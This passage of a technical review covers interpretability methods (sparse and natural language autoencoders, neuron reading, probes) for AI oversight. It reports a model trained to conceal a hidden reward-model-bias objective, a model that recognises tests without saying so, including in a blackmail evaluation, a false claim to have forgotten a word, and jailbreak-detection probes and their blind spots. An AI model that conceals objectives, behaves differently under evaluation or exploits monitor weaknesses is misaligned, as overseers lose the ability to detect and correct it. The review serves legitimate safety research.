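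Most of these features were not strictly discoveries. The dictionary had too many entries to inspect, so the team mainly searched it with prompts about concepts they already had in mind, such as "backdoor". The dictionary still saved them from building a labelled dataset for each concept.

A better example of discovery began when researchers asked a model to forget a word. The model replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in the conversation. The researchers looked at which entries were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They write that they might not have predicted this feature. However, they already knew that the reply was false, which told them where to look.

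Even in a single prompt, it can be hard to tell which active entries matter. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The entries for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the most effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked 70th and 97th by activity. The team found the entries by reconstruction, but had to measure their effect on the output to pick out the relevant ones. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

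Templeton and colleagues also stressed that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. Testing this requires a model with a known problem and an investigator who has not been told what it is. A newer kind of autoencoder has done better than SAEs on a test like this.

### Autoencoders that use words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse code with English text. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

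1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The activation itself, rescaled, takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens. The verbalizer then writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description. It has the original model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own final activation into a reconstruction.
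3. Training adjusts both models to lower the average of

   ||h − R(t)||²

   where h is the original activation, scaled to length one, t is the description and R(t) is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from ordinary language. The NLAs the team evaluated explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance in activations.

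Describing activations in words removes one of the main limits of a dictionary. An SAE gives a concept its own entry only if the concept is frequent enough across the whole corpus. An NLA writes a new description for each activation and can use any concept that language can express, so a rare concept can appear if it accounts for enough of that one activation. The NLA's two models still need to have learned how activations represent the concept.

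The team used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it answered, and often before the prompt contained any plausible hint. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A supervised method would have needed the right question to find this, and the researchers doubt they would have thought of it.

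### Unspoken awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated a description for each, and had another model judge whether any description referred to an evaluation. This grader's judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had judged by hand.

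The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model's output contained no mention of a test.

Test awareness can't be observed directly, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure in all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise. These results make it likely that the descriptions carry real information about test awareness.

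The percentages do not measure how strongly or how often a model suspects a test. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The 50 sampled tokens could easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand tokens, and the descriptions of even the tokens next to such a remark often did not mention testing. A low percentage is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of the test.

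### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model for an auditing game in which teams of researchers tried to discover its hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This model was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The biases included favouring recipes with chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

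The auditor in the new experiment was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned that these biases were a documented phenomenon, not just find odd habits such as adding chocolate to an omelette.

Earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. In a previous study, an SAE helped auditing agents when its training text included the invented documents, and the agents failed otherwise. The recovery principle would predict this, because reward-model bias is presumably almost absent from ordinary text. The result also means that the overseer needed a dictionary trained on the same documents that revealed the secret.

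Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA only on generic text. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, and the NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of it. When agents could search only the earlier part of the data, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search worked well and the NLA did not help. The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. It had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

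This is the strongest evidence so far that an unlabelled method can uncover a hidden objective, but the researchers had some advantages that a real overseer would lack. They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The explanations from an NLA at a later layer included some of the particular biases but not the idea behind them. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit they had already seen with its cause.

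Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a simpler setting, in which models were trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the differences to an NLA. For most of the models, its descriptions revealed the word.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, which researchers call confabulation. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post about the method's public release, call confabulation a significant shortcoming and ask for better reliability tests.

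Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about specific details, and that statements which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They could check these statements against the text, but nobody can do that for a statement that attributes an unstated suspicion to the model, and these patterns may not hold for such statements.

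In principle, reconstruction should discourage false statements, because a false detail should not help rebuild the activation. When the team deleted individual statements, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify any single statement. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, under the standard training method, the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

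The loss rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. If the phrase "a letter from a king" leads the reconstructor close to the right activation, the loss rewards the verbalizer for writing it even when there is no letter. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) demonstrated this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. Pairs of verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the explained variance. That rules out a code in the exact wording, but a false detail that survives translation could still act as a signal.

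A description can also be distinctive without being informative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's work on a similar system, whose descriptions were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not as proof that the descriptions were good.

### How much credit reconstruction deserves

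A warm start, as well as reconstruction, shaped these NLAs. The team used it because when they started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the explained variance rose. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text that broke off at a random point and wrote a short analysis of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these analyses from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the analysis. This is why Lin and Chanin call the training "mostly unsupervised".

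The warm start alone brought the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4, roughly half of the final value. It also determined what a description looks like. Another AI model was instructed to list the four or five features most important to a language model's prediction of the next words. NLAs therefore begin with a human judgement that descriptions should cover what is relevant to the output, so their success does not clearly favour reconstruction over task relevance.

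The language models also had prior knowledge. In the audit, the NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already held what that model had learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew this knowledge out. The SAE was also trained to reconstruct, at the same layer and on the same kind of generic text, but it had no such knowledge to draw on and did not help in the audit. Most of the difference between the two tools must therefore come from something other than their shared reconstruction objective.

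Still, reconstruction training helped somewhat after the warm start. The NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike halfway through. Scores on tests with known answers also rose for all three Claude models the team studied, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. But when the researchers retrained verbalizers to answer specific questions about activations, the version with only the warm start sometimes did better than versions with more reconstruction training.

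It seems that the language model supplies the concepts, the warm start supplies the format, and reconstruction pushes the descriptions to depend on the particular activation. Researchers could measure reconstruction's contribution more directly by giving a second verbalizer the same amount of extra training on summaries instead. If agents with that verbalizer found the hidden objective just as often, reconstruction would explain little of the first verbalizer's success.

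## The case that reconstruction describes the data, not the model

A dictionary that rebuilds activations well has captured regularities in them, but its entries may not be the variables the model computes with. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the entries often are not those variables. They expected methods that decompose one layer at a time to find "features of the activations", which help to explain that layer's statistics, and to miss "features of the model", which the model's later computations use.

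They also suggested more exact definitions, in which features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of the activations in bits, and features of the model are those that make its causal graph as simple as possible. This graph has a point for every feature and a line from each feature to the later ones it helps compute. The SAE loss resembles the description length, and none of the loss's terms depends on the graph.

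### How the two kinds of feature can differ

Activations can carry structure that the model never uses. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and every pair in its data happens to lie on a complicated curve. The network may treat x and y as independent and still compute its answer correctly. An analyst will find the curve in the activations, because they are transformed inputs, and may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

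One commenter accepted this problem but thought researchers could largely solve it by considering each feature's effect on the output. That would remove the curve, but it would also remove a feature for "this is a test" in a model that recognises tests without acting on them, and an overseer would want to keep that feature.

Even when the model uses some structure, a dictionary may divide it differently from how the model does. The Apollo researchers imagine a curve that winds through ten dimensions. A dictionary could approximate it closely with 500 entries, each covering one short segment. The model's later layers might instead use 100 directions that follow most of the curve only roughly but trace a few crucial segments in fine detail. The researchers report that an SAE trained on the activations entering the first layer of GPT-2 small splits the model's representation of token position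 into many entries that each cover a short segment.

The same problem affects combinations, like the farmhouse entry in the house-price example. The Apollo researchers describe a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. The sparsity penalty also favours one entry for each combination here. The commenter saw little harm in this, because an analyst can work out what the model does with "red" by tracing the effects of "red square" and "red circle", which together cover every red object in the example.

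The hardest case is a network that approximates a function, such as a layer of ten neurons that computes x². Each neuron's output is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of the ten outputs that approximates x². The weights in that sum determine the only direction in the ten-dimensional space that matters later on. An SAE or PCA uses only the activations, so it will probably return other directions. The problem would be harder to notice in a realistic network. The researchers imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each, so the functions have to share neurons. Many dictionary entries would then seem to almost make sense.

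The commenter replied that these entries would at least be active on the inputs where the model needs x². An analyst could also find x² itself with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers doubted that a basic transcoder could do this.

These replies reflect a disagreement about what a dictionary is for. The commenter saw an SAE as a translation of the model's internal language into human concepts, so knowing that a model represents red squares is very useful even if its own units are "red" and "square". The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations with no error. The analyst would still have to work out the model's features from its later computations, and they consider this the whole purpose of a decomposition. The commenter's best response was that people find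 concepts much harder to recognise in raw neurons, which was the common view at the time.

The Apollo researchers suggested addressing this by making better guesses about how computations are structured, using information from several layers, or decomposing the model's weights. One way to use later layers is to train a dictionary end to end, so that it preserves the model's output. Lee Sharkey, who gave feedback on the Apollo argument, now leads work on decomposing weights. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Sharkey, gives part of the motivation for that work. In some networks, the directions for the seven days of the week lie in a plane, so a simple rotation turns each day into the next, but a list of seven sparse features leaves out this arrangement.

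However, weights cannot entirely replace activations. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can tell whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be safe for one kind of data and dangerous for another.

### A common feature against a rare one

Reconstruction can miss a feature that has a large effect on the output. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more entry and there are two candidates. Feature A, which might track commas, is active on 20% of tokens at strength 1. Feature B, which might track an attempt to deceive an evaluator, is active on one token in 10,000 at strength 3.

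Without the sparsity penalty, the earlier formula for what a dictionary saves by including a feature becomes pa², where p is the share of tokens that contain the feature and a is its strength. An objective based on the output would give a different score. If each unit of the feature changes the output by g, leaving it out changes the output by ga, and the average squared change is

pa²g²

Suppose that g is 0.1 for A and 10 for B.

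| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature B, if rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Strength | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Score for reconstruction | 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Effect on output per unit | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Score for effect on output | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.00009 |

Reconstruction gives the free entry to A, which scores more than 200 times as high as B, while the output-based objective gives it to B. But the output-based score also depends on frequency, and B scores higher than A only if it occurs more often than about once in 450,000 tokens. If B occurred once in 10 million tokens, A would get the entry under both objectives. A feature with no effect on the output scores zero on the output-based objective however common it is, so only reconstruction gives any reason to include it.

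Defenders of reconstruction can reply that a larger dictionary has room for both A and B. With two free entries, either objective would include both, so the scores determine only which features are left out. This is correct, but the dictionary may need to be very large. By the rule of thumb from Claude 3 Sonnet, it would need about 10 million live entries for an even chance of containing a separate entry for the rarer version of B. Training may also fill the extra entries with combinations such as "red square" instead of rarer features.

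### Dictionaries with enough room

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. They made artificial activations by adding together about 20 of these directions at a time, at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with as many dictionary entries as there were features (3,200) and a target of 20 active entries.

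When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, the top-k SAE, recovered 99.9%. The team then varied the features' frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, which is closer to what researchers see in real models. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, consistent with the recovery principle.

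The top-k SAE's near-perfect score shows that recovery was possible, at least when the features were equally common, even though the test was very hard by one standard. The quantity K log(N/K), which sets how many dimensions sparse coding needs, was about 101, and there were only 100 dimensions. The other types found different dictionaries that reconstructed the activations reasonably well, so explained variance alone does not show that a dictionary has found the true features.

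For real models, where nobody has a list of true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third let the dictionary's directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

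| Version | Explained variance | Detecting a concept with one entry | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative entry, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the entries can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak in Paris. The team also asked a language model to describe what activates an entry, then tested whether the description predicted the entry's activity in other text. The nearly fixed version scored 0.88 on this test and the fully trained version scored 0.90.

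These differences are surprisingly small, but the nearly fixed version is less random than it sounds because it can still learn a good deal. A direction made of 0.8 of its starting point and 0.6 of some feature's direction satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with random directions did much worse at reconstruction and editing. They came closest at detection, where a dictionary of 73,728 entries will contain some that correlate with a concept by chance.

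Across models and layers, full training gave significantly more explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better detection in 21 and better editing in 20. Full training therefore helps, and the results are mainly evidence against using these scores as proof that a dictionary has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

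### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 entries from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of what activated the entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the entry.

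In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. As a control, the team replaced each token's input vector in a trained model with new random numbers every time the token appeared. This destroyed the link between the text and the activations, and the scores fell to about chance.

A random network has learned nothing, so its interpretable entries must come from the text and the network's basic design. The team suggests that text consists of sparse, overlapping features and that even a random network largely preserves them. This supports the Apollo researchers' claim that activations contain structure from the data that the model did not learn to use.

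However, the entries themselves differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, entries at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. The dictionaries did reflect what the model had learned, but the usual score did not measure it. For an overseer, an entry that is active on the word "evaluation" is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises tests, and one that is active on many tests with no shared wording would be much better evidence.

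The similarity in scores also has exceptions. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think language differs from chess because its useful concepts are already sparse in the data.

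### One direction with nearly all the variance

In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values at certain tokens. These massive activations help draw the model's attention to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

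An SAE can then get an excellent score while missing much of everything else. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ (1 − explained variance) / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction, and the SAEs did not explain 33% of that remainder. The unexplained part was only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported explained variance was 99.96%.

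The dominant direction also distorted measures of which entries matter. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much worse the language model predicted text when they deleted each one. They trained a second SAE on the same activations from a different random start. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked entries had no close match in the second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

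This happens because a top-k SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. It can use one entry that points along that direction, or several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each training run finds a different group. Deleting one member of a group breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error, which harms the model's predictions. In four models, removing only the part of an entry that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage. An entry can therefore appear relevant to the output because of how the SAE arranged its dictionary, so measuring effects on the output does not always reliably find features of the model.

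Delisle and Tan's repair, which they call a bypass, has three steps.

1. They subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction.
2. They train the SAE to reconstruct what remains.
3. They add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model.

In the affected models, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 entries that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 33.9% and the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%. The bypass probably works by freeing capacity, since in three of the models, ordinary SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active entries on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurred.

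Olshausen and Field did something similar in 1996 when they whitened their photographs to stop broad variations in brightness from dominating the error. In both cases the researchers kept reconstruction as the objective but had to decide for themselves which parts of the data should count less.

The problem was absent in the two Gemma models, where the dominant direction held 70% and 78% of the variance. It also disappeared with the older kind of SAE that penalises the sum of the weights, because entries that point only partly along the dominant direction need larger weights to rebuild it. The bypass makes the most important entries reproducible, but even with it, only 44% to 68% of all entries recurred in another run. A researcher who finds an interesting entry should therefore check whether a second dictionary contains it.

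### Entries that match a feature but never respond to it

A dictionary can also contain an entry that matches a feature's direction but is not active when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested for this in its eight-dimensional toy network. For each of 22 known features, it found the dictionary entry with the most similar direction and checked whether that entry became active on inputs that contained only that feature. It called an entry causally inert if the entry never became active on those inputs, because deleting an inactive entry changes nothing.

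The study's headline figure of 77% should be read with caution. It comes from 17 of the 22 entries in a deliberately poor dictionary, and only one of those 17 met the study's matching threshold, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a more controlled repeat, 3 of the 18 matching entries in the poor dictionary were inert, as were 2 of the 22 in a good one.

Those few matched almost perfectly in direction, and the toy network's use of superposition explains them. The network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and both members of a pair matched the same dictionary entry. Because the encoder sets negative values to zero, the entry responded to only one member. The study ignored sign when matching, so it may have missed another entry that pointed the right way and did respond. Forcing the shared entry to a negative value still strongly raised the feature it had not responded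 to in the output, so a researcher could use the entry to change the network's output but not to detect that feature.

The same study examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching entry, even with a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matching entries are inert in real dictionaries. But an overseer can easily avoid choosing an inert entry by running the model on a few known examples and checking that the entry is active.

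### Reading the network's own neurons

All these problems arise because researchers train a second network, the SAE, to study the first. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that training a second network is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition. The essay reinterprets that evidence and concludes that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks.

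In the image network InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata found that none did. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, but after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata therefore blames design faults and weak tools for most of the early confusion.

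For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures develop gradually during training. One neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

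Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that mainly detects a politician may also activate weakly for the politician's associates and campaign merchandise.

Other studies from 2026 support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a transformer's MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons'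 activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of neurons, they could also tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

One of the Apollo researchers' objections doesn't apply to neurons. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a neuron is a real unit of the computation regardless of the data. But their argument still applies to anyone who interprets a neuron only from the text that activates it. In the x² example, each of the ten neurons has a simple description, but none of them represents x². Tigges and colleagues partly address this by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output.

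Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still read the fact from them, but only by looking at them together.

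One practical objection is the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many by hand, even if each had a clear label, so Cammarata's proposal depends on AI agents doing much of the reading. The test did not measure whether each neuron has one main job, so it does not contradict the 90% figure.

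*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, principal components explained activations more completely than neurons did, and people found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, predates the improvements that made later networks more legible, but this is untested.

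A narrower version of Cammarata's claim would leave a greater need for dictionaries. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. This is because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the MLP neurons directly but would still need a way to separate the features in the residual stream. Korznikov, Heap, Delisle and their colleagues all trained their language-model SAEs on the residual stream, so the weaknesses they found would still matter.

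## Detecting known risks: dictionaries against labelled detectors

An overseer who can already name a risk can label examples of it and train a probe on them. A dictionary could still help if its entries were better inputs to a detector than raw activations. Researchers have tested this on many targets since the start of 2025, and probes trained directly on activations have usually performed better.

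### Why a dictionary might help

An SAE computes its sparse code z from the activation x, so z cannot contain information that x lacks. A detector built on z can therefore beat one built on x only by making better use of the same labelled examples.

When labels are scarce, this hope is reasonable. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so with only a few dozen labelled prompts, many directions separate the two groups perfectly. Most of these depend on coincidences in those prompts and would fail on new ones. If the dictionary has an entry for the target, training the detector only requires finding that entry. A detector that uses a few meaningful entries should also be less likely to learn irrelevant clues, so it might work better on unfamiliar text.

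### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether this benefit appears in practice. The team collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team used published SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and took the activation at the last token of each text.

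They built each SAE probe in three steps.

1. They passed the training activations through the SAE's encoder.
2. For every dictionary entry, they compared its average strength on "yes" texts with its average on "no" texts. They kept the k entries with the largest differences, usually with k set to 16 or 128.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each of these entries a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

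The competing methods, which worked directly on activations, were logistic regression, the same regression on the leading principal components, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With this many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on some dataset by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores only that one on separate test data. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes add something useful, including them should raise the test score.

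With up to 1,024 training examples for each dataset, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team was not surprised, because a dictionary adds little when data is plentiful. They then made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the team varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
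| Imbalanced data | "Yes" examples made up 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts in another language or style, for 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the tests with wrong labels and shifted data, the validation set would have misled the simulated practitioner, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

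One dictionary entry shows how a detector can fail on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the score fell to 0.64 because the entry did not activate on the French phrase. An overseer who had seen the entry described as "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this.

The team also tested whether SAE probes failed because they included irrelevant entries. They had a language model rank eight entries by relevance and dropped the least relevant ones. On two tasks this raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem seems to have been that even the relevant entries did not generalise.

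### Newer designs and longer texts

Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published new SAE designs, several of which improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from SAEs of eight designs, all trained on a smaller Gemma model. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scores varied by much more than the apparent improvement.

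This is only an indirect test of whether better reconstruction helps detection, since the designs also differ in other ways. Another result suggests that it sometimes does, because SAEs that allowed more active entries gave better probes, and such SAEs usually reconstruct activations more accurately. However, they achieve this accuracy by giving up some of the sparsity that was supposed to make the entries meaningful. The total number of entries made little difference, perhaps because most of the 113 targets are common enough to appear in a small dictionary.

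An earlier test at Anthropic, on a biology dataset, had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That test let the probe use the whole text by taking each entry's highest value over all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

They then looked for an equally good way to use whole texts without a dictionary. Taking the highest value of each number in the activation works poorly, because single numbers in the activations they studied are unlikely to have a meaning of their own. Instead, they trained a probe with two vectors, q and v, which gives a text the score

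Σₜ αₜ(xₜ·v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what the probe detects in it. When this probe was added as a baseline, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent success had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues present their study as one careful data point and acknowledge that detection is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. If so, a poor result would be weak evidence about whether the dictionary's features are real. But the study shows that an overseer with labels has little reason to train a dictionary first.

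### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to an overseer's work. The task was to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, even if they include a jailbreak (text designed to make the model ignore its rules). A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it, so the label measures oversight relevance rather than output relevance.

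The team made harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart. Jailbreaks disguised some of the harmful prompts, while some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless request.

A dense probe, which uses every dimension of the activation, reached an AUROC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE entry could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 entries fit them and handled new prompts of the familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected a few meaningful entries to generalise better than a dense probe.

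They suspected that the SAEs, trained on general text, lacked features specific to conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Most variations they tried in this training made no clear difference.

The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, Dz, instead of the original activation. The probe lost only 0.0018 AUROC on new prompts of the familiar kinds but 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, which would bring its AUROC down to about 0.95. A detector at that level ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the dense probe. Further training on chat data reduced the 0.048 loss only to 0.039.

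A small reconstruction error can still fall along the direction that an overseer's question depends on, as the earlier calculation with w·e suggested. Here the error seems to have removed information that mattered little for familiar prompts but was needed for new jailbreaks. Neither explained variance nor a test on familiar prompts would have revealed the problem.

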